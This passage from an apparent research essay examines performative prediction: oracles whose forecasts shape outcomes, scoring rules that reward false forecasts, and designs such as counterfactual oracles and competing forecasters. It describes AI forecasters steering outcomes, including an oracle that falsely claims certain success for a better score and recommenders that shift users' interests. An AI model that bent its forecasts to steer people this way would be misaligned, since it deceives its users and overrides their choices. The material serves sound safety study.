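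Perdomo also shows that forecasts that pass all such tests can be the least accurate ones available. Suppose that announcing any forecast up to 0.5 makes the true chance of an event 0.01 higher than the forecast, and announcing a higher one makes it 0.01 lower. A forecaster that alternates between 0.5 and a number just above it matches the results on average, but its squared error is about 0.25, as high as any forecast's can be here. Announcing 0 or 1 would give the lowest error, 0.01, but the event would almost never happen if the forecast were 0 and almost always happen if it were 1.

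Several papers from 2026 describe easier ways to reach stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* links stability to low regret. A learning method has low regret if, in the long run, it does about as well as the best fixed model would have done in hindsight. Such methods reach stability without any special guarantee that retraining has a fixed point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* reports similar results for retraining language models, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* covers how to reach stability with as few model releases as possible. These results would help an oracle find a self-consistent answer for the founder, but she has three such answers, and stability gives no reason to choose one over the others.

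### Several right answers

Accuracy doesn't settle the choice between forecasts either. If the oracle tells each of a hundred founders in the same position 0.1, about ten will succeed, and if it tells them 0.9, about ninety will. Its forecasts are well calibrated in both cases. The expected squared error of a self-consistent forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.16 at 0.8. Rewarding the oracle for low error would therefore steer it away from 0.8, but would not favor 0.9 over 0.1, even though about eighty more companies would succeed at 0.9.

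Something other than accuracy must therefore determine which answer the oracle gives. It might choose the most hopeful number, the lowest number to protect investors, or the number closest to what would have happened if the founder had never asked. Heitzig says that any such rule gives the oracle discretion over the founder's world "on grounds the question never supplied". A capable system could learn to use this discretion to bring about outcomes it prefers, such as a world easier to predict.

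Heitzig doesn't object to the influence itself, because people consult oracles to learn something and act on it. This differs from two positions that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) takes from the philosopher Khosrowi. On the "appraisal" view, a forecast's influence can be good, so a forecaster might announce 0.9 because success is better than failure. On the "mitigation" view, the forecaster should model how people will react and correct for it. Khosrowi rejects both views because letting values shape forecasts can make them less credible, and cancelling out their influence can lose its benefits.

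The founder's case adds a difficulty for each view. If her investors learn that the oracle chooses hopeful numbers, they may stop believing it, and then its forecast of 0.9 would no longer come true. If the oracle models their reactions perfectly, it gets the function g, which has three self-consistent answers.

### Reporting a set

Heitzig's remedy is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The oracle then has to estimate what would happen after each possible report. Let f(C) be the chance of success once it has reported the set C. For a single number, f is the same as g. If the set contains several numbers, the founder reacts to the whole range, and the ambiguity unsettles her. Where m is the midpoint of the range and w is its width,

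f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

The 0.4 is the chance of success if the oracle refuses to answer, which Heitzig treats as reporting the empty set. A wider range moves the result closer to 0.4.

Reporting all three self-consistent forecasts, {0.1, 0.8, 0.9}, would make the report false. Their range has a midpoint of 0.5 and a width of 0.8, so the chance of success would become 0.52 × 0.417 + 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.41, which isn't in the set.

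At a minimum, then, the set should contain the result of announcing it. Heitzig shows that this requirement is too weak. The whole range from 0 to 1 always meets it, but the founder learns nothing from that answer. There is also no smallest set that meets it, since {0.1} and {0.9} both do and have nothing in common, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The requirement also doesn't account for readers who narrow the answer down. An investor who reads "between 0.1 and 0.9" may decide that the true value is probably about 0.7, and the report gives him no reason not to.

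Heitzig therefore requires that every reading of the set lands back inside it. A reading is any part of the set that the readers might adopt and act on as if it were the whole answer. The set must also contain nothing extra, so every value in it has to be the result of some reading. In symbols,

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The empty set counts as a reading because it is a subset of every set. Every acceptable answer must therefore include the baseline of 0.4, so {0.1} and {0.9} are no longer acceptable. If announcements had no effect, f would be the same for every report, and the only acceptable answer would be a single number, the ordinary forecast.

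There is always a smallest acceptable set. To see why, let F(C) be the set of results of all the readings of C. Adding values to C adds readings and removes none, so F(C) can only grow. A set C is closed if F(C) lies inside C. The range from 0 to 1 is closed, so at least one closed set exists. Let L be the set of values that all the closed sets share.

L lies inside every closed set C, so F(L) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since F(L) lies inside every closed set, it lies inside L, so L is closed. It follows that F(F(L)) lies inside F(L), so F(L) is also closed and therefore contains L. L and F(L) are then the same set, so L is acceptable. No acceptable set can be smaller, because every acceptable set is closed and so contains L.

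This is a case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which, unlike the 1954 proof, doesn't need continuity. The theorem gives an answer even for Bob. If he always either acts or doesn't, whatever set he reads, the smallest acceptable answer is {0, 1}. The oracle would tell him that he will certainly do it or certainly not do it, which he can't falsify or use.

For the founder, the oracle can build the smallest set in stages. It starts with the empty set, whose result is 0.4. The readings of {0.4} give 0.4 again and g(0.4) = 0.31. The readings of {0.31, 0.4} add 0.23, from adopting 0.31 alone, and 0.27, from adopting both numbers. As the stages continue, the values approach 0.1, and Heitzig also adds such limits to the set. The final set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 and separate values up to 0.40.

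If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, its answer is 0.10 to 0.40. Heitzig proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the smallest range always runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated corrections of the baseline would lead to.

This low answer leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts at 0.4, below the 0.8 threshold, and never gets past it. Heitzig therefore offers a second, "even-handed" rule, under which the oracle reports the smallest acceptable set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For the founder, that set is the range from 0.10 to 0.90.

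Both answers have drawbacks for her. Suppose she will leave her job only if the start-up has a better than even chance of succeeding. The low answer would lead her to stay, even though the company would probably succeed if everyone expected it to. The even-handed answer wouldn't help her decide. Both answers would also affect her prospects, as Heitzig's formula shows.

| The oracle reports | The chance of success becomes |
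|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.10 to 0.40, the smallest range | 0.22 |
| 0.10 to 0.90, the even-handed range | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |

The ranges also omit the oracle's most useful finding, that the start-up would fail if everyone expected it to fail and succeed if everyone expected it to succeed. The oracle could tell the founder this instead, but she and her investors would react to that message too.

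### Who makes the choice

Heitzig argues that a rule fixed in advance leaves the oracle nothing to choose. The rule doesn't favour high or low numbers, and swapping the labels "success" and "failure" wouldn't change it. But whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the oracle should give the smallest answer or the even-handed one, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision". In the founder's case, it is the difference between a 0.22 and a 0.41 chance of success.

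That is still an improvement, for much the same reason that tournament organisers settle the tie-break rule before the first match. The person who writes the rule has to apply it to every question, without knowing which founders will ask or what would suit them. Other people can read the rule and check whether the oracle followed it. The benefit disappears if someone writes a rule for this founder after seeing her reaction function, because that person is then choosing her future, as an oracle that picked 0.1 would be.

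Small errors in the oracle's estimates can also greatly change the rule's result. Suppose the oracle estimates that the start-up would have a 0.79 chance of success if the oracle refused to answer. The smallest range is then 0.10 to 0.79. If the estimate is 0.81 instead, the smallest range is 0.81 to 0.90. The founder therefore gets a warning or an endorsement depending on a difference of 0.02 in this estimate.

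Nobody can check that estimate directly, because the founder only ever reacts to the report she gets. Heitzig lists the estimation of such untested reactions as an open question. In the proposed design, one network estimates the reactions and a separate search applies the rule, and the network never learns from which answer the search settled on. This should stop the network from learning to tilt its estimates towards a favourite answer, but they could still be wrong by 0.02. (Heitzig also suggests the rule as a way of picking among answers in the Scientist AI design.)

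The even-handed rule has an advantage that the table doesn't show, which is that it can be read as leaving the choice to the people whose company and money are at stake. Its answer includes 0.9, so the founder and her investors may adopt that number, and if they all do, it comes true. The low answer can't be read that way. But the founder can't adopt 0.9 on her investors' behalf. Heitzig's function f treats all the readers as if they settled on the same part of the set, so it doesn't cover the case where she believes 0.9 and quits her job while they believe 0.1 and don't invest.

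## An oracle rewarded for being right

Heitzig designed the rule for an oracle that can choose among several self-consistent forecasts. But an oracle can also steer the founder's prospects when only one forecast is self-consistent, if its makers reward it for being right about what happens after people read its answer.

Suppose the founder's investors react more simply than before, so that a forecast of p gives her a chance of success of

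g(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.8, because 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The makers score the oracle by squared error, so its loss is (1 − p)² if the start-up succeeds and p² if it fails. Its expected loss is

g(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − g(p)) × p² = 0.4 − 0.3p

which falls steadily as the forecast rises. At 0.8 the expected loss is 0.16. If the oracle announces 1, the start-up has a 0.9 chance of success and the expected loss is only 0.10. An oracle trained to minimise its loss would therefore tell the founder that she is certain to succeed. This is false, but it scores better than the truth, just as exaggerating did for the coin whose chance of heads depended on the forecast.

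The loss is the square of the forecast's error plus the remaining uncertainty about the result, g(p) × (1 − g(p)), which even a perfect forecaster could not avoid.

| The oracle announces | The chance of success becomes | Squared error of the forecast | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.1275 | 0.13 |
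| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Raising the forecast from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.01 to the first part of the expected loss and takes 0.07 off the second. The oracle's score depends on how predictable the founder's company is, not on how well it does, so she benefits here only because her prospects were already good. If her investors were gloomier and g(p) were 0.1 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.2 and the expected loss would be 0.1 + 0.3p. The oracle would then do best by announcing 0, which would cut her chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1.

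Repeated retraining, which took the coin's forecaster to its stable forecast, does not have this effect. It moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.65, then to 0.725, and so on towards 0.8. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows that when reactions are linear, as here, a developer can stop after two rounds and calculate the stable forecast. The second step (0.075) is half as long as the first (0.15), so the slope of g is 0.5. The part of the success rate that does not depend on the forecast is 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the stable forecast is 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The loss-minimising oracle ends up at 1 instead, because its training compares forecasts by the results each would cause.

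### Why the truth rarely scores best

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest forecasts get the best expected score as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. When it does, other proper rules have the same weakness. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which only honesty gets the best score, there are cases like the founder's, where only one forecast is self-consistent and a false forecast scores better. They also show that such cases are typical. If the reaction function is smooth and drawn at random in a reasonable way, with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

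For example, suppose the oracle exaggerates slightly, saying 0.81 instead of 0.8, and the founder's chance becomes 0.805. The forecast is wrong by 0.005, which adds 0.000025 to the expected squared error. But the result is also slightly easier to predict, which reduces the expected error by 0.003, over a hundred times as much. For squared error, this reduction disappears only if small changes in the forecast have no influence on the result, or if the self-consistent forecast is exactly one half, where the result is most uncertain and a small push either way barely changes that uncertainty.

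The less the oracle's forecast influences the outcome, the smaller the maximum error of its best-scoring forecast. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the forecast misses by at most the steepest slope of g times the forecast's distance from one half. In the founder's case the limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual miss is 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences over the five outcomes. Real readers may react much less than the simulated ones, so these figures mainly show that the problem isn't confined to specially chosen examples.

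A different scoring rule can help with yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the probability it produces, provided there is a known limit on how strongly readers react. However, these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and they prove that any rule with the same guarantee has this drawback. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule gives such a guarantee, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small.

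These special rules also don't stop an oracle from choosing between self-consistent forecasts. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced. The oracle scores best by announcing about 0.1 or about 0.9, depending on which end of the scale has the higher stakes. Announcing about 0.9 would be almost perfectly honest, but it would probably cause a bank run that announcing about 0.1 would probably avoid.

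Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, extend this work and suggest scoring only the first part of the loss, the forecast's own error. The makers can't observe that error directly, because they see successes and failures and not probabilities, but they can estimate it from several results. If n start-ups in the same position received the same forecast p and a share s of them succeeded, the estimate is

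(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for luck in a finite sample. Suppose the oracle gives 100 founders a forecast of certain success and 90 succeed. Its estimated error is 0.01 − 0.09/99 ≈ 0.009. If the forecast is 0.8 and 80 succeed, the estimate is 0 − 0.16/99 ≈ −0.002, so the honest forecast does better. On average, the two estimates are exactly 0.01 and 0. All self-consistent forecasts have an average score of 0, so the oracle for the bank would no longer gain by choosing 0.9 over 0.1. This seems the most direct way to remove the incentive, but it needs at least two results from the same situation under the same forecast. A lender or a weather service could often supply them, but the founder's company will succeed or fail only once.

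### Changing the effects

A false forecast that scores well doesn't prove that an oracle is outcome-seeking, since the oracle could announce 1 for other reasons. A tester can use Kenton and colleagues' method to check whether the oracle's outputs would have been different if they had affected the world differently. A finished system often can't adapt, so the tester has to consider the oracle together with its training.

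Two oracles could both tell the founder she is certain to succeed, and nobody could tell them apart by their answers, even if they were trained differently. Suppose the first was fitted to a fixed archive of twelve similar start-ups, all of which succeeded and whose founders had never seen a forecast. The second was trained to minimise its loss on thousands of founders who read its forecasts and reacted according to g(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p.

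To apply the test, suppose readers had ignored forecasts and the chance of success had been 0.8 whatever the oracle announced. If the makers repeated the training, the first oracle would still announce 1, because the archive would be the same. The second would announce 0.8, because exaggeration would no longer make the outcome easier to predict. The second oracle, together with its training, is therefore outcome-seeking, and the first is not.

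But the choice of which effects to change matters, because an honest forecaster also responds to its readers. The table also includes a third oracle, whose makers retrain it on the latest results and treat those results as given.

| How the makers trained the oracle | Output if g(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p | Output if readers ignore it and the chance is 0.8 | Output if g(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed archive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
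| By retraining on the latest results | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| By scoring the results its forecasts cause | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The middle column shows the difference between the honest oracle and the steering one. The self-consistent forecast there is still 0.8, and all that changes is what the other forecasts would have brought about. An oracle that changes its answer for that reason alone was using its influence. In the last column, gloomier investors change the output of both oracles, so a changed answer there isn't evidence of steering.

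A system trained on past data can still fail the test. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed recommender system that would choose posts using the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the developers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommended posts would change the data, then the model and finally the recommendations. By this test, the recommender would be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The founder's first oracle is safer, partly because nobody in its archive had read a forecast and partly because it reports what it found there instead of picking the answer with the best predicted effect.

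A forecaster can also be one half of a system that seeks outcomes. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic is trained only to predict accurately, and the actor only follows those predictions. Kenton and colleagues point out that anyone who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the world.

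### Steering that nobody designed

Developers would not normally build the second oracle on purpose, but they might build it by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early demonstration of this. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" when some behaviour would improve a system's performance but its training method doesn't lead it to that behaviour. It shows that changing the training method can reveal such an incentive, even if the measure of performance stays the same.

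In the simplest test, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best forecast for each was 0. But the model could make the first number easier to predict. If it forecast above 0.5 for the second number, the first would be exactly 0 at the next step. Forecasting that high made the model's current forecast worse. Ordinary training, which adjusts a model to reduce its error on the current step, almost never led the model to do this.

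Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many models learn side by side. At intervals, the procedure replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies the copies' settings. Models trained this way often overshot, especially in large populations. This didn't require any individual model to plan ahead, because models that happened to overshoot got easier numbers to predict, made smaller errors and so were copied more often.

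Steering can also appear without this kind of selection. In another test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the agent to maximize only the current turn's reward, so it should have defected every time. Yet in three of five runs with a standard method called Q-learning, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It had usually made the same move on the turn before, so its records paired cooperation with the rewards from earlier cooperation. The fugitive's evidential calculation is similar because it uses his choice of city as evidence about a book he can't change.

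As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the models through separate copies of the environment, so any model that made the future easier did so for a competitor. In most settings, this brought the results of both tests close to normal. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic and people who liked what they saw came back more often. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Because the researchers built these effects into the simulation, the experiment is evidence about training methods, not about how much real news services change their readers.

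*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways steering might arise. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise badly once people start acting on its forecasts. So although training on a fixed archive removes the reward for steering, it doesn't guarantee that a capable model won't steer afterwards.

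### Scoring only the unread answers

If an oracle can raise its score by influencing people who read its forecast before the result is known, its makers could score it only when nobody has read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, called erasures, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the result and scores the oracle with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise the oracle gets a score of 0 whatever it says, and people read the answer only after the oracle has shut down. The oracle can't improve its score by influencing readers, because its score depends on its answer only when nobody reads it. Its best answer is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads the forecast.

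*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two parallel worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The score depends only on the second world, so the oracle has no incentive to change the first.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If the public saw it, a company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from the hidden cases, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the public ones. For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the trained network forecasts 6. If the public sees that forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast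 would have been 10.5.

The oracle answers as if nobody will read its answer, but Heitzig objects that anyone who reads it knows this assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in. Suppose the founder would have a 0.6 chance of success if the oracle's answer stayed hidden. The oracle tells her 0.6, and her investors' reaction to the forecast raises her chance to 0.7. She could correct the number only if she knew how they would react, which is part of what she wanted to find out.

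Heitzig's objection is convincing for the founder but much less so for someone asking for a warning. A health minister who asks how many people will fall ill may want to know what will happen if nobody responds to the forecast, so that the government can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about risks in general, saying that the most useful predictions are the ones that lead people to prevent what they predict. It also describes a version in which erasures happen only inside the world model the system uses for planning.

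The original design has practical drawbacks too. The oracle trains only on hidden answers, so people have to give up some answers they wanted. The result also has to become known without anyone acting on the forecast. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment after the oracle's answer is hidden. And if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may end up forecasting a world in which they have read the second one's answer.

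### Setting forecasters against each other

An oracle can also avoid the problem by forecasting what will happen under each possible response. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing if an oracle puts the chance of many Covid cases above 50%. Distancing prevents the cases, and without it there are many, so any single forecast is wrong. But the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" stays true after the officials read it. Similarly, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank whose forecasts raise its customers' interest rates could predict the risk of default at each rate.

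Conditional forecasts give the oracle a new way to influence what happens, because its readers use them to decide what to do. Suppose the founder can launch product A, with a 0.5 chance of success, or product B, with a 0.25 chance. If the oracle reports both numbers honestly, she chooses A, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, she chooses B, and its expected squared error falls to about 0.19. She will never find out that the forecast for A was false, because she won't launch A.

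Hudson traces an example of this kind to Othman and Sandholm. They proved in 2010 that when there is one forecaster and the reader always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can rule out such lies. Boeken and colleagues prove a related result for readers who may respond in other ways. Rewarding the oracle according to how well things turn out for the founder would remove its incentive to lie about A. But she would first have to specify how much she values every possible outcome, which Hudson considers one of the hardest parts of making AI systems safe.

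Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If the founder's choice makes the result easier to predict, all the forecasters gain equally and the gains cancel out. For example, if two forecasters both honestly report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the founder chooses B and each scores 0. If one of them instead reports 0.5 for A, and the founder goes by the highest forecast for each product, she chooses A. The honest forecaster then has an expected squared error of 0.16 and the other has 0.25, so the honest one scores 0.09 better.

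Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can do better by changing its own report, the founder chooses the best product and gets honest forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that set the forecasters directly against each other have this property. Forecasts for the products she rejects may still be inaccurate, although a rival could exploit very large errors.

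Hudson tested this in a small artificial environment with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker usually chose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately made steering easy by letting the training procedure calculate how each change in a forecast would affect the decision-maker's choice.

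Models trained without competition became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because they had steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. In the competitive versions, a model played against either an exact copy of itself or a slightly different version, which Hudson made by randomly switching off parts of the network. Accuracy kept improving both for the actions taken and across all eight, and so did the decision-maker's results.

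A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different versions reduced the steering faster and further than removing the incentive did. Hudson suspects this was because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions during training. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of forecasters and the way the decision-maker combined their reports. Neither Hudson's experiments nor those of Krueger and colleagues used a language model, so although they show what a training method can reward, they don't show how often current AI systems steer their users.

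The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. Suppose one forecaster knows the founder's true chances with both A and B, while the other is right about A but wrongly gives B a 0.6 chance. A founder who picks the option with the highest forecast will choose B. The better-informed forecaster has no reason to prevent this, because it expects to beat its rival on B and only to tie on A. Using two copies of the same model makes such differences less likely, but the copies will also share any mistakes.

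Conditional forecasts also have to cover every way readers might react. Hudson describes a professor who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify what she would order. A forecaster could predict that she won't enjoy her meal and so lead her to order something cheap. Similarly, a forecast of 0.9 for product A might encourage the founder's investors to put in more money, even though she had already decided to launch it. She could ask about "A with two million from investors" and "A with one million" separately. Hudson shows that she could search a long list of such options by repeatedly halving it, so a thousand options would take about ten comparisons. But she would still have to include her investors' reactions in the list, and any reaction she left out would give the forecasts a way to influence the result.

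## A language model predicting text it is writing

The founder's oracle could affect her start-up only because people read its forecasts and acted on them, but when a language model writes, its forecasts affect the text they predict even if nobody reads them. Developers first train the model on existing text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts it to give the actual next token a higher probability. To make the trained model write, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

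Suppose the text so far is "The diner ordered the", and the model gives "red" 0.7 and "white" 0.3. During training, somebody had already written the next word, so the forecast could be badly wrong. When the model is writing, the program adds "red" 70% of the time because the forecast is 0.7. If the forecast were 0.2, "red" would come up 20% of the time. The reaction function is g(p) = p, so every forecast is self-consistent, whereas the founder's oracle had only three such forecasts. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another. (Some programs always add the likeliest token. Any forecast above 0.5 then makes "red" certain, and only 0 and 1 are self-consistent.)

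The forecast therefore settles the thing it is about, as Hawk-Eye's ruling does. But pretraining, the first stage of training, does not prepare a model for this. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that during pretraining a model never encounters the consequences of its own outputs, so it has no incentive to recognise them. When it starts to write, it may read its own words as if someone better informed had written them.

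### Mistaking a pick for evidence

A game adapted from *Shaking the foundations* illustrates the problem. A prize is behind one of two doors and a frog is behind the other, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that door. A model learns from records of the expert's picks and what was behind the doors, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

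The model forecasts the expert well. Before the expert picks, it gives each door ½. Once the expert opens door 1,

P(prize behind 1 | expert picks 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

which is correct. Now the model plays the game itself. Its forecast is still ½ for each door, so the program picks one at random, say door 1. The text now looks just like the records in which the prize was behind door 1, and the model predicts the prize with certainty. It would have been equally certain after picking door 2. The expert's pick depended on where the prize was, but the model's pick depended only on a random draw.

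The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention, written do(pick 1). Something has set the pick from outside, so it carries no information about where the prize is, and each door keeps its probability of ½:

P(finding the prize | do(pick 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The model should learn where the prize is only when the door opens.

In longer games, the model can keep making the mistake even after bad results. *Shaking the foundations* also describes five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model picks the third machine at random and wins nothing.

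| Probability that the third machine is the best | If the model treats its pick as evidence | If it treats its pick as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pick | 20% | 20% |
| After the pick | 60% | 20% |
| After the machine pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

In the left-hand column, the model is more confident in the machine after losing on it than before playing. The paper shows three simulated runs of twenty rounds for each method. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs when it treated its picks as evidence, but it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every run when it treated them as interventions.

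The same thing can happen in ordinary text. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The text now names Maxwell as the author, and the model continues as if that were established. The error is small if the text already contains the author's name, for instance because the user pasted in the title page.

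In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in real language models. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns, and replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more mistakes. Larger models handled long histories better, but were no better at handling the mistakes in them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were producing the most likely continuation of the text, which after many wrong sums is another wrong sum. A person's past errors are also evidence that she will make more, but reading about them doesn't usually make her worse at arithmetic.

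### Teaching a model which words are its own

*Shaking the foundations* proposes a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, an expert who knows where the prize is watches the model play. The model forecasts the expert's pick, and the program draws the model's own pick from that forecast and adds it to the text. The expert then reveals which door hides the prize. Training penalises the model for having given that door a low probability, whichever door the model itself picked. Training also scores, in the usual way, the model's forecast of what is behind the door it picked. Because the model's picks lead to the prize only half the time, it learns to forecast a probability of ½ that the prize is behind the door it has picked.

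This requires an expert who can respond to the model's picks. Recordings aren't enough, no matter how many the developers collect. If the expert in a recording opened door 2 and the model picks door 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next. The developers could switch to a recording that starts with door 1, but the prize is behind door 1 in all of those, so the model would learn the old mistake again.

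Douglas and colleagues let the model act and then trained it on the results. A small model had to set fifteen switches to open a padlock. Five of the settings changed from game to game, and only the experts in the training data knew them. After training on the experts' games, the model expected the lock to open as soon as it had set those five switches. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. A measure of the gap between its forecasts and the true chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, although the rate at which it found the code barely rose, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Marking the failures is essential, because, as *Shaking the foundations* warns, retraining a model on its own text alone will only confirm its delusions.

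### Where the comparison with a deliberator fails

Ramsey held that a person's present act can be evidence about the past for other people, but not for her while she is acting. Treating a machine's pick as an intervention gives the machine much the same rule, but for a different reason.

The model's picks at the doors are unrelated to where the prize is, so in a thousand games it would find the prize about five hundred times. If it expects to find the prize every time, it is wrong about the frequency, and the evidential and causal calculations both give ½. The fugitive's choice of city, however, is correlated with what Death wrote in the book. If he treats his choice as an intervention, he ignores that correlation, and the two decision theories disagree about whether he should. The door example therefore shows that a forecaster shouldn't infer causes that her act doesn't have, but not that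 a deliberator must ignore what her act reveals about its actual causes.

The comparison also fails on timing, because Ramsey was writing about an act as the person performs it, whereas the model applies the rule to picks that are already in the text. For its next pick, the model has a probability for each door, and it needs these probabilities because the program selects a door solely by drawing from them. Levi's deliberator, by contrast, may have no use for the corresponding option-credences.

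### Asking a model what it would do

A language model's output forecasts only the next token. To find out whether the model can forecast a whole answer, or its behaviour in another situation, researchers have to ask it for a prediction.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early test on models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. A typical question asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if asked to continue a list of animals. The researchers then gave the model the list in a separate session and checked its prediction. Before any special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of task.

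Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o was the stronger model, but after training on the same facts about Llama, it predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's answers by training it on another model's answers, without asking it about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

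The models failed on longer outputs, such as predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues suspect that the models succeed by self-simulation, in which a model works out internally what it would write and then reads off the second letter. That would explain why the models failed on stories, since a model can't compose a whole story before producing its first word.

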